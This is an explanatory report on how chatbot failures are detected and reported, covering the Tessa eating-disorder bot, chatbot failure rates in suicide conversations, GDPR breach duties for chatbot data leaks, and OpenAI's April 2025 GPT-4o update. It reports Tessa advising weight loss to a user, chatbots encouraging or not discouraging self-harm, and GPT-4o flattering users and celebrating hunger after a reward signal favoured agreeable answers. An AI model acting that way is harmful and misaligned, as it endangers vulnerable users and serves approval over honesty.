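Psychologists built Tessa with funding from NEDA and software from X2AI, a company also known as Cass. Tessa delivered an eating disorder prevention programme to at-risk women aged 18 to 30 through eight conversations on subjects such as exercise, bingeing and the thin bodies in advertising. The psychologists wrote the replies in advance, and the software chose among them by fixed rules.

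Scripted replies could still go wrong. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes how Tessa asked users when they had felt best about their bodies. One user mentioned a time when they were underweight, and Tessa replied that it was "awesome" to remember feeling confident.

The team found such exchanges because seven of its members read the transcripts every month. From December 2019 to May 2020, they went through up to 52,129 user comments and about 105,000 replies from Tessa in at most 60 hours. They replaced most of the automatic praise with neutral wording. In the comments from 10 March 2020 onwards, they found only a few minor errors.

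A randomised trial then tested the scripted bot on 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers gave one group access to Tessa and put the other on a waiting list. According to *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2022), concerns about weight and shape fell slightly more in the Tessa group, with a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation at both three and six months. General symptoms of eating disorders also fell more at three months, but the difference had gone by six months. Tessa made no difference to depression, anxiety or how far the women had adopted thinness as an ideal.

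The most encouraging result was that the odds of staying free of a clinical eating disorder were 2.37 times as high with Tessa as on a waiting list at three months, and 2.13 times as high at six months. Comparing Tessa with a waiting list cannot show whether it worked better than a leaflet, but the trial was much stronger evidence than most chatbots have. NEDA agreed to offer the bot on its website, MDedge reported.

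### The upgrade and the dieting advice

In 2022, Cass added a feature to Tessa that used generative AI, so the bot could compose answers that no psychologist had written. According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), Michiel Rauws, the founder of Cass, called this part of a "systems upgrade" and said NEDA's contract covered it, while Liz Thompson, NEDA's chief executive, said nobody had told the association and it would not have approved. In TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice*, Thompson said the arrangement had left "zero opportunity for generative programming".

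Whichever account is right, the chatbot on NEDA's website was no longer the one studied in the trial. The trial tested scripted replies, so it provides little evidence about a system that writes its own.

By spring 2023, NEDA was closing its telephone helpline after more than 20 years. Fortune (2023) reported that Tessa was to replace the staff on 1 June, although Thompson later said people had mistaken two separate decisions for one. Late in May, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, tried the bot and asked how it supported people with eating disorders. When she followed up on its answer, Tessa advised her to lose one to two pounds a week, stay under a daily calorie limit and eat less than she burned.

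Maxwell told Michigan Public that this might sound harmless to most people, but that a focus on weight loss fuels an eating disorder. Someone reviewing Tessa's replies without knowing who was reading them might have approved them. Maxwell posted about the conversation and sent NEDA screenshots, and less than 24 hours later, on 30 May, the association announced that it had taken Tessa down. NEDA partly blamed "bad actors" who had tricked the bot, but Maxwell had opened with an ordinary question for a helpline.

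There had been earlier warnings. In October 2022, Monika Ostroff, who runs another eating disorders charity, provided screenshots of Tessa telling her to choose fruit over "unhealthy" snacks. NEDA passed them on, and the wording soon disappeared. Rauws said the wording came from the scripted part of the bot, but Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the team that built Tessa, denied that her team had written it. Rauws also said Cass had dealt "right away" with a complaint about the generative feature in early 2023. Thompson said she did not know which event he meant.

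There were probably three complaints within eight months. After each of the first two, Cass fixed the answer and left the bot running. If NEDA and Cass had kept a shared log of complaints with the date, the question and the full reply, they could at least have agreed on how many there had been. They might also have asked in early 2023 why a bot with scripted answers was producing new answers.

Both people known to have complained worked in the field. Someone with an eating disorder who wanted to lose weight might have welcomed Tessa's advice and told nobody, so the users at greatest risk were among the least likely to report it. The published accounts name no user who fell ill because of the advice, but this is weak evidence that nobody did.

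### Confiding in a general assistant

Many people now take such problems to general assistants, which no clinician designed for the purpose. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst. In autumn 2024, her parents knew she was anxious and sleeping badly, and blamed her job search. She told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts, but not her parents, her therapist or her best friend, and she later died.

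A user like Maxwell can send screenshots, but Rottenberg's family and therapist could not have reported conversations they didn't know about. OpenAI would have had to recognise the danger from the text alone.

Tests from October 2026 suggest that ChatGPT still misses many such moments. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American non-profit Common Sense Media, ran more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* found that after the launch, the chatbot missed more than a quarter of the crisis referrals that the testers thought it should have made. OpenAI had also promised alerts to parents, including new ones about eating disorders, but explicit talk of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts produced no alerts.

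OpenAI disputes the findings. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), citing Reuters, quotes a spokesperson as saying that the alerts can take hours to start working after a parent links an account, so most of the tests may have ended too soon. Common Sense Media replied that some accounts had been linked for long enough and that none of the test accounts had received a timely alert. Only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations received any alerts. The tests triggered two alerts across 450 prompts, according to the headline of Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026).

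A delay of hours would explain some of the silence, but such a delay is dangerous if a teenager is at risk on the first evening. The accounts belonged to testers, so no child was harmed, and a rule that requires harm would not make any of this reportable.

### Twelve database entries, an estimated four million failures

To find out how common such failures are, Mengesha and colleagues wrote a "monitoring question" before looking at any data. It specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count, and over what period. For self-harm, they considered conversations in which users in the US seek support from AI chatbots over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They asked in how many of these, in a calendar year, the chatbot encourages such thoughts or behaviour or fails to discourage them. They then compared 2024 with 2025.

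The researchers began with the public trackers. They used a language model to search the AI Incident Database for matching entries, then checked the results. Of the 12 entries the search found for 2025, only six described individual people. Three reported safety tests, and three were composite accounts, such as a warning from the American Psychological Association.

The OECD monitor returned far more matches, mainly because many were duplicates or composite accounts. After the researchers removed these, four individual cases from the two years remained.

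To estimate the scale of the problem, the researchers started with a figure published by OpenAI: about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations that contain explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied this share to their estimate of all American chatbot users, which they built from ChatGPT's user numbers, its share of web traffic to AI chatbots and the proportion of its users in the US. They then used OpenAI's test results to estimate how often the chatbot responded badly: 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

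| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Matches in the OECD monitor before cleaning | 8 | 77 |
| Individual cases in the OECD monitor after cleaning | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated conversations at risk | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations in which the chatbot failed | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Failure rate | 60% | 33% |

The failure rate fell by almost half, but three times as many conversations were at risk, so the number of failing conversations rose by two-thirds. Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern, in which more people are exposed but each exposure is less dangerous, "mitigating." Someone who saw only the tracker entries would conclude that chatbots had become several times more dangerous, but looking at the failure rate alone might mean missing 1.6 million additional failures.

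Most individual cases in the trackers involve a death, an injury or a lawsuit, whereas the estimate counts a conversation as a failure if the chatbot merely doesn't discourage the user. Nobody knows how many of the 4 million led to harm.

One entry can also cover a very large number of events. The language model estimated that the AI Incident Database described 2 instances of harm for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Almost all of the increase came from two composite entries, one about OpenAI's own statistics and the other about harmful chatbot personas.

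### How far to trust the estimate

The estimate's weakest input is the failure rate, because Mengesha and colleagues took rates from tests that use unusually difficult conversations and applied them to ordinary ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports one such test, in which an updated GPT-5 complied with the company's guidelines in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to produce bad answers, and it warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic".

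The true number of failures could therefore be much lower. If ordinary conversations failed a tenth as often as the test conversations, the 2025 total would be about 400,000 instead of 4 million. The researchers allowed for a twofold error in their harm figures, but that margin looks too small for the absolute numbers.

The trend is more reliable, because an error that stays the same in both years cancels out. It also has some support from real use. OpenAI estimated that answers falling short of its guidelines on self-harm and suicide had become 65% less frequent in actual traffic since the August version of GPT-5. The company didn't publish the rate before or after, so outsiders can't tell how common such answers were or are. Even with their narrow margins, Mengesha and colleagues gave "mitigating" a probability of only 59%. They gave a 32% chance that the data could not support any classification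 and about a 10% chance that things were getting worse per conversation.

The largest assumption is that every chatbot resembles ChatGPT, both in what people tell it and in how it answers. OpenAI's share of users fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years, so the assumption covered more and more people about whom OpenAI had no data. If ChatGPT failed in 8% of these conversations in December 2025 but every other chatbot still failed in 60%, the overall rate was about 29%, more than three times the estimate. Google had published no comparable numbers for Gemini by May 2026.

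Smaller assumptions add to the uncertainty. OpenAI's 0.15% describes users around the world in late 2025, but the researchers applied it to Americans in both years. The figure also counts users rather than conversations, so someone who returns to the subject five times in a week counts once, while a conversation that lasts three weeks may count three times. OpenAI says small differences in measurement can change such figures a lot because the conversations are rare.

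Yearly totals can also miss changes within a year. Based on the study's inputs, about 31,000 conversations a week failed in January 2024, when 34 million Americans used chatbots weekly. In December 2025, with 243 million users and a failure rate of 8%, the number was about 29,000. If usage grew steadily during 2025, the number would have reached roughly 150,000 a week by July. A regulator who compared the two annual totals would see a growing problem, although the weekly number had just fallen by about four-fifths. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise and fall within a single period.

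### Newer figures

OpenAI has since reported more improvements but few absolute numbers. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses improved by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% when the signs of danger were spread over several conversations. The post does not update the 0.15% figure. If that share still held in September 2026, when ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, about 1.5 million would have had such a conversation each week.

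In October 2026, OpenAI published its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports that this figure is an average and that fewer than 2% of teenagers chat for more than three hours without a break. Figures on time spent are useful for judging dependence, but they can miss a serious conversation, because a teenager can describe a plan to end his life in two minutes.

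Anthropic published test results for its Claude models in December 2025 but did not estimate how many users raise the subject. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that involved a clear risk, but in only 86% of longer conversations. In a third test, Opus 4.5 continued real conversations that had gone badly with older models and recovered 91% of the time, compared with 36% for Opus 4.1. Its failure rate could therefore be accurately reported as 1.4%, 14% or 9%, depending on the test.

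Rates of harm also vary in independent tests, so one company's figures may not be typical. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), which used simulated users in crisis, found serious harm in 8–12% of trials with Claude Sonnet 5 and 10–23% with GPT-5.5. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) tested 18 chatbots in conversations with simulated teenagers. When the teenager turned down an offer of outside help, the average failure rate across all the test's criteria was 23.7%. With an added instruction about teenagers' needs, the rate was 12.9%. A deployer can write such an instruction in an afternoon, so two products built on the same model may have very different rates.

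Dieting advice like Tessa's also remains a problem. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) asked several models about eating disorders and found potentially harmful content in 18% of GPT-5's answers, 58% of GPT-5.1's and 54% of GPT-5.2's. The two newer models also did worse than GPT-5 on suicide and self-harm, so failure rates don't always fall from one version to the next. The tests did not include the safeguards that OpenAI adds in ChatGPT. Most of the researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, a mental health chatbot that scored much better on these questions.

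Real conversations are the best evidence, but researchers rarely get them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56.4% of them, and encouraged or facilitated it after 9.9%. The study was about conversations that had become delusional, so these users were not typical, but among them failures were common outside the laboratory too.

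### Reporting events, rates or both

For Tessa, a report of a single event worked. Maxwell sent a few screenshots, and NEDA knew which product had produced the advice and could switch the bot off the next day. Nobody needed to know what share of Tessa's conversations went wrong, because on an eating disorders website one answer recommending dieting is reason enough to look for the cause. A rate might even have caused delay, because if the bot had recommended dieting in one conversation out of 200, someone could have argued that 99.5% was a good result.

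The same approach doesn't work when there are millions of failures. Four million a year would mean about 11,000 reports a day from the US alone, most of them about private conversations in which the user never recognised the failure. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that individual reports can't capture harm this diffuse and personal, and that authorities need surveys and data from the companies instead.

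But a rate depends on what the company divides by, and a company that could choose would presumably publish the lowest rate. Stamatis and colleagues examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash and found three in which a user talked about self-harm and received no crisis resources. Those three are 0.015% of the whole sample, 0.38% of the 800 conversations that screening software had flagged, and 3.75% of the 80 in which clinicians confirmed a risk that Ash's own safety classifier had missed.

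It also depends on what counts as a failure. Partnership on AI (2026), a non-profit coalition of AI companies and other organisations, says the industry has no agreed way to identify suicidal thoughts or to define an appropriate response. In OpenAI's reviews, clinicians agreed on whether an answer was desirable in only 71–77% of cases. When a company reports that 8% of answers failed, that rate is smaller than the 23–29% of cases on which those clinicians disagreed.

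Describing the individual events can correct some of this. In one of Ash's three failures, the user wrote an ambiguous abbreviation at the end of the conversation. In another, Ash persuaded the user to promise to contact a person but gave no hotline number. In the third, the user had received crisis resources a week earlier and later thanked the bot, saying that the urge to self-harm had passed. Each counts the same in the rate as would a conversation in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm.

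Each case of severe harm therefore needs its own report, however low the rate. A death like Sophie Rottenberg's would be impossible to pick out in a table covering millions of conversations, and the transcript might reveal a fault that averages would hide. For frequent failures with uncertain consequences, a large provider could report how many conversations were on the subject, how many it checked and how many failed, along with its definitions and the model version. The totals matter as much as the percentage, because the estimate for 2025 shows that one can rise while the other falls. California's yearly count of crisis referrals doesn't include the number of conversations at risk or the number of failures.

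Monthly figures would be more useful than annual ones. They would have shown the improvement in August 2025 within weeks and would show a deterioration just as quickly. A sudden jump after an update could then require an immediate report, even if nobody had yet linked it to an injury.

A small deployer's failure rate is mostly noise. If twenty customers a month ask a pharmacy's bot about medicines and one gets a dangerous answer, the failure rate is 5%, but the next month it may be zero. The pharmacy should report that one answer to its vendor. A vendor with hundreds of pharmacies could combine their figures into a meaningful rate.

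There are two serious objections to reporting rates. Calculating a rate requires a person or software to read conversations that users believed were private, and people who know this may stop confiding in the chatbot without turning to anyone else. A company can limit the intrusion by reviewing a sample and publishing only totals, but it can't eliminate the intrusion. OpenAI and Anthropic already scan conversations for signs of suicide risk, so the additional intrusion would be fairly small for them.

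The other objection is that companies that publish their figures attract bad headlines, while silent competitors avoid them. Because OpenAI chose to publish, its figures were used to represent the entire industry, and its 0.15% entered the AI Incident Database as part of an incident. This is an argument against relying on voluntary disclosure. If every large provider had to publish the same kinds of figures, none would suffer for being the only one to do so, and researchers would no longer have to assume that Gemini behaves like ChatGPT.

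### Which tests Tessa meets

Tessa's dieting advice predates the rules in Europe and the American states, but it is a good test of them because the danger was obvious to experts and no injury is on record.

| Test | Does the advice to Maxwell meet it? |
|---|---|
| OECD, AI hazard | Yes, because the advice could plausibly have made someone ill |
| OECD, AI incident | Only if it actually harmed a user |
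| AI Incident Database | Probably, as a near miss, because Maxwell's own experience kept her from following it |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No, because there is no known serious harm |
| California's SB 243 | No, because operators count only crisis referrals |
| Virginia's SB 796 (not enacted) | No, because no user is known to have needed medical attention |

Of the American laws, California's Adam's Law comes closest. If Tessa counted as a companion chatbot, which is doubtful for a prevention programme, Maxwell could have complained to the attorney general without proving injury.

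In the EU, medical device law might have covered Tessa, because software intended to prevent a disease can be a medical device. That law requires manufacturers to report malfunctions that might have led to a serious deterioration in someone's health, even if no one was harmed. The manufacturer would still have had to accept that ordinary dieting tips were dangerous for these users. A general assistant that gave Maxwell the same answer would normally fall outside that law, because its maker does not market it for preventing eating disorders.

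The snack advice from October 2022 would have met fewer of these tests. It was milder, one tester reported it, and the wording was removed soon after she complained. It was at most a hazard, and no authority would have wanted a report about it. NEDA and Cass should each have logged it so that somebody could find it when the next complaint arrived.

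## Chatbot conversations that became public

European law already requires businesses to report leaks of personal data by a chatbot, whatever the chatbot's risk class. If a shop's bot shows one customer another's name, address and order, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies just as it would if the shop lost a laptop holding those details. How the data got out also matters, and two leaks from 2025 had very different causes. In the Meta AI app, users published their own chats, apparently without realising it. In the Salesloft Drift theft, intruders used a website chat tool to reach the customer records of hundreds of companies.

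### The Meta AI app's public feed

Meta released a separate app for its AI assistant in April 2025. The app included a Discover feed, which Meta described as "a place to share and explore how others are using AI", according to The Week (2025). By June, people could scroll through strangers' questions about rashes, bowel problems, immigration and court cases. iPhone in Canada's *Meta AI App Accidentally Broadcasts Private Chats to All* (2025) reports that some of these chats identified the person asking.

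No break-in had occurred, and Meta insisted that a chat became public only if its user chose to share it. But some users seemed to think that the Share button saved a chat privately, according to Android Authority's *Meta AI's public feed is a gold mine of accidental oversharing* (2025). The non-profit Mozilla Foundation complained that the app lacked the icons and other cues that mark public posts in Meta's other apps.

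Some critics described the feed as if Meta had published the chats on its own. An early Mozilla Foundation petition accused the company of "quietly turning private AI chats into public content". Reports that users misunderstood the Share button are more specific and convincing. They also make the case harder to fit into data protection law, because the users did press the button.

Other users and journalists discovered the problem by reading the feed. Many of the people affected did not know their posts were public until strangers warned them, according to AlternativeTo's *Hundreds of private chats are being exposed in Meta AI's new app*. Wang and colleagues classify the case as "limited visibility", meaning that users cannot tell what a system is doing or has already done. They found this problem in 38 of the 695 incidents they studied. In another of the 38, an Amazon Alexa speaker recorded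 a couple's private conversation and sent it to one of the husband's employees, and the couple found out when the employee told them.

Meta does not appear to have published the number of people affected, although the first petition asked for it. A later version, Mozilla Foundation's *Meta* (2025), asked the company to notify everyone who had shared a chat publicly and explain how to delete it. Only Meta could have notified them all, since it knew which accounts had posted.

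### The Salesloft Drift theft

The American software company Salesloft sells Drift, a chat tool that businesses put on their websites. Many businesses connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. The connection relied on access tokens, which let one service open another without a password. Intruders stole these tokens from Salesloft and used them to copy the records. The theft did not involve the chatbot's answers.

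According to CyberScoop, Salesloft later said that the intruders had been active for months, through June 2025, before they obtained the tokens. Most of the dates that follow come from *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, by Larsen, Lin and colleagues at Google (2025), and from Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company that had Drift on its website.

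| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8–18 August | Intruders copy data from Salesloft's business customers |
| 20 August | Salesloft cancels the tokens and publishes a notice |
| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft tell Cloudflare |
| 26 August | Google publishes a report on the theft |
| 28 August | Google extends its warning to every service connected to Drift |
| 2 September | Cloudflare tells its affected customers |

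The Hacker News (2025) reports that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected. Nobody seems to have counted the people whose data those organisations held. *Salesloft, AppFolio Face Class Action Over Data Breach* (Caulder, 2025) describes a lawsuit alleging that the theft exposed the data of more than 72,000 people through a single Drift customer, the property software company AppFolio. These people had dealt with real estate businesses that used AppFolio. A warning from Salesloft might therefore have to pass through AppFolio and a real estate business before it reached a tenant.

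A shop owner could also have mistaken the first warning for routine maintenance. Krebs on Security (2025) points out that Salesloft's notice of 20 August mentioned a "security issue" and asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, but did not say that anyone had stolen tokens. The two companies notified Cloudflare directly three days later, six days after the intruders had taken its data.

Cloudflare then took ten days to work out what its customers had typed into support messages and notify them. It wrote software to search the stolen text for passwords and found 104 of its own access tokens. The software company Elastic received no notice that it was affected, but it investigated anyway and found one exposed email account. A small business that waited for a notice would probably not have investigated.

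Individuals could wait much longer to be notified. Salesforce told OneDigital, an American financial adviser, about the breach on 22 August 2025, according to Rankiteo's *Salesloft and OneDigital Investment Advisors*. The stolen data included clients' names and Social Security numbers. OneDigital began notifying the people affected on 8 April 2026, more than seven months later.

### What the GDPR requires

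The GDPR assigns duties to controllers, which decide why and how to use personal data, and to processors, which handle the data on a controller's behalf. A shop that uses a vendor's chatbot is normally the controller, and the vendor is its processor.

Article 4 defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the loss, destruction, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to them. It can be accidental, and nobody needs to have suffered harm. Articles 33 and 34 then create four duties:

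- **The processor tells the controller** about any breach "without undue delay". It may not keep quiet because it considers the breach minor.
- **The controller tells the data protection authority** without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. It doesn't have to if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk.
- **The controller tells the people affected** without undue delay if the breach is likely to put them at high risk. There are exceptions, for instance if encryption made the data unreadable.
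- **The controller records every breach**, including those it doesn't report, with the facts, the effects and what it did about them. The authority can check these records.

The first report to the authority can be incomplete. It should give the approximate number of people and records involved where possible, along with the likely consequences and the countermeasures. A business that neglects these duties risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

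The Drift theft meets the definition, because the support records included names, email addresses and phone numbers. For people in the EU, Cloudflare would have had 72 hours, from 23 to 26 August, to report to an authority unless it judged a risk to them unlikely. That deadline would have fallen a week before it finished its analysis. The theft also shows that the rules let a slow vendor delay a controller's report, because the controller's 72 hours normally start only when it hears from the processor, and the processor has no fixed deadline.

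The Meta AI feed is a much more doubtful case. Meta could argue that a person who presses Share has authorised the disclosure. A user could reasonably reply that she thought the button saved the chat privately, but she would still have to explain how a button that worked as designed was a breach of security.

Article 25 of the GDPR fits the case better. It requires default settings that keep personal data from becoming accessible to an unlimited number of people without the individual's intervention. A regulator could question whether accidentally pressing a button counts as intervention. But Article 25 governs design and does not require anyone to report anything. Meta would have had 72 hours to notify the data protection authority if a hacker had posted the same medical questions on the same feed.

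### The proposal to raise the threshold

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR to reduce the number of breach reports. The changes were part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that also postponed much of the AI Act. A controller would have to notify the authority only if a breach was likely to cause a high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72, according to LexBlog (2025). The data protection authorities would also prepare a common template.

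None of this is law yet. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations can start only after that (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). National leaders had called for a deal by the end of 2026 (Council of the EU, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament*, 2026), but that no longer looks possible. As of December 2026, the 72-hour limit and the lower threshold still apply.

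The higher threshold would matter more than the longer deadline. Businesses must currently report some breaches to the authority but not to the people affected. Under the proposal, these breaches would appear only in the business's own register. The lawyer Tim Hickman, whom White & Case (2026) quotes, expects the longer deadline to make very little difference to most companies, since first reports are brief anyway and the details follow later.

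That would remove a useful check. An authority that learns of a breach can decide that the business has underestimated the danger and order it to tell the people affected. Under the new rules, the authority would normally not hear about a breach that the business had wrongly rated as moderate risk. Even so, the EU's data protection authorities support both changes, according to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*.

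The authorities opposed another part of the package, which would have narrowed the definition of personal data. The member states rejected that change too, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The definition matters for chatbots because a vendor may store transcripts without customers' names. In November 2026, Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, warned its customers about a hack at its supplier Fireworks AI. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the intruders accessed chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces, and that most of the transcripts could not be attributed to anyone. A transcript that nobody can link to a person carries little risk. But people often type their names, addresses and illnesses into a chat, so a company has to read the text to be sure that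 it doesn't identify anyone.

### One customer's order shown to another

Suppose a customer of the cleaning products shop asks the bot where her parcel is, and it shows her a stranger's name, address and order. On Tuesday at 10 a.m., she emails the shop a screenshot. This is a personal data breach, even though the disclosure was accidental and the customer meant no harm. The owner must enter it in the register. The owner must also notify the authority by 10 a.m. on Friday, unless the breach is unlikely to put the stranger at risk.

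The European Data Protection Board, in which the national authorities work together, discussed a similar mix-up in guidelines from 2021. A retailer sent two customers each other's shoes, with packing slips containing their personal data. The board considered the risk low, so the retailer had to document the breach but did not have to notify the authority or the customers. It still had to contact the customers to get the shoes back.

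The shop's owner could probably reach the same conclusion about a single order for descaler. But the retailer knew that it had mixed up two parcels, whereas the owner doesn't know how many other people have seen someone else's order. The transcripts would show this, but the vendor may be the only one who can search them. If the product is at fault, the vendor must also tell every other shop whose customers' data was leaked.

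The contents of the order matter as much as the number of people. This is how the rules would probably apply to three leaks:

| What the bot shows to strangers | Register | Authority, current rules | Authority, proposed rules | Customers affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One name, address and order for descaler | Yes | No | No | Not required |
| The same details for 50 customers, seen by people the shop can't trace | Yes | Yes | No | Not required |
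| One name, address and order for an HIV test | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A single fact can change these results. If the person who saw the descaler order was a violent former partner looking for the customer's new address, the risk would be high and the owner would have to warn the customer immediately.

### Too many reports and too few

The law firm DLA Piper's annual survey found an average of 363 GDPR breach notifications a day across Europe in the year to January 2025, and 443 a day in the following year. In the first of those years, organisations in the Netherlands reported 33,471 breaches and those in Germany 27,829, although Germany has more than four times as many people.

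Dutch organisations are unlikely to be that much worse than German ones at protecting data. Either many Dutch organisations report breaches that regulators don't need to know about, or many German organisations fail to report breaches that regulators do need to know about. The survey can't show whether one or both of these explanations are true.

The penalties encourage businesses that know about a breach to over-report, because they can be fined for keeping quiet but not for sending an unnecessary form. The authorities support a higher threshold, which suggests that they could do without many of these forms. Under-reporting is harder to measure because unreported breaches don't appear in the statistics. Some businesses presumably hide breaches, but others never discover them. A higher threshold would reduce unnecessary reports, but it wouldn't help a shop notice that its bot is showing orders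 to strangers.

### What other chatbot failures could borrow

The breach rules are useful mainly because they depend on the danger to people rather than the type of product. The GDPR's rules would cover the pharmacy's opening-hours bot, which Article 73 of the AI Act leaves out, as soon as the bot revealed one customer's prescription. The GDPR also requires reports when there is a risk of harm, so an authority can learn of a leak before anyone has misused the data.

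The vendor's duty under data breach rules would also work well for chatbots. A data processor has to tell its client about every breach without judging how serious it is, which makes sense because the client knows its customers and the vendor doesn't. A similar rule would have required Cass to tell the National Eating Disorders Association each time it received a complaint about Tessa's dieting advice.

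A duty to inform the people affected would help most with false refusals. The furniture shop does not have to report its bot's wrong answers about the delivery charge as a breach, since no data leaked. A rule modelled on Article 34 would require the shop to write to the 392 customers who had not complained. Its threshold would need different wording, because losing €30 is not a high risk to anyone's rights and freedoms.

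The 72-hour limit would be harder to reuse. Someone whose password has leaked can change it three days later, but a customer who has read that she should double her dose of blood pressure tablets needs a warning the same evening. A few weeks would be enough for the delivery charge.

The register is the easiest part to copy, and it partly solves the problem of businesses judging their own failures. A shop may decide that a leak is too minor to report, but it must still record it, and an inspector can later ask why the same minor leak appears repeatedly.

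But a register of chatbot failures would need a narrower entry rule than a register of data leaks. Leaks are fairly rare in a small shop, and it is usually clear whether a stranger saw someone's address, whereas wrong answers happen every day and people can disagree about whether an answer was wrong. A shop that had to record every wrong answer would soon stop trying. It could manage a register of answers that a customer complained about, was harmed by acting on, or could have been injured by following. The owner might still worry about creating evidence against herself, but businesses already have this worry under the GDPR, which requires them to keep a register of leaks anyway.

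### Which other tests the two leaks meet

Outside data protection law, the results are almost reversed. The feed counts as an AI incident, even though it may not have been a breach, and the theft probably doesn't count as one.

| Test | Meta AI feed | Drift theft |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, AI incident | Yes | Doubtful |
| AI Incident Database | Probably, because the app's use exposed private information | Probably not, because the AI did not cause the exposure |
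| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No, because the app is not a high-risk system | No, for the same reason |
| California's Adam's Law, operator's reporting channel | Yes, if it had been in force and a child's chat had appeared | No, because customer service bots are exempt |
| American data breach laws | Probably not, because nobody broke in | Yes, where the data included items such as Social Security numbers |

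The OECD's *Meta AI App's Public Feed Exposes Users' Sensitive Data* (2025) classifies the feed as an incident because the app's use led directly to privacy violations and emotional distress. Article 73 would not cover either leak, even though data protection is a fundamental right.

The intruders in the Drift theft needed only the tokens, and a calendar or newsletter tool with the same access would have served them equally well. One could argue that the theft also meets the OECD's definition, which accepts indirect harm from the use of an AI system, because the companies would not have lost the data without their AI chat tool. But by that reasoning, trackers would have to include every company hacked with a chatbot's stolen password.

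## Manipulation and the ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the chatbot began to flatter its users and agree with them too readily. There was no security breach or software crash. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

### How the update passed its tests

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the cause. After a model's initial training, the company adjusts it with reinforcement learning, in which several "reward signals" score its answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually points to a real fault, but users also tend to favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes, though each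 had looked useful on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

The update then went through several checks. Offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged flattery. Staff had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but no test required for launch measured it.

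OpenAI released the update because users in the A/B test liked it, despite testers' doubts, and later described this decision as "the wrong call". OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI also used to train the model, so the test partly measured how well the model had learned to get good ratings.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained, and some of the answers they shared were dangerous. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes one person who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, which ChatGPT supplied. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong, and it changed ChatGPT's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. The programmer and blogger Willison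 (2025) wrote on 30 April that several journalists who wanted to cover the problem had already contacted him.

OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. A user who noticed that ChatGPT had become more enthusiastic about her plans therefore had no reason to attribute this to a change in the software rather than to the quality of her plans. The company has since promised to announce even subtle updates and to block launches over behaviour problems. Its two public accounts of the update don't include how many flattering answers ChatGPT gave or how many people acted on them.

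### Persuasion, flattery and manipulation

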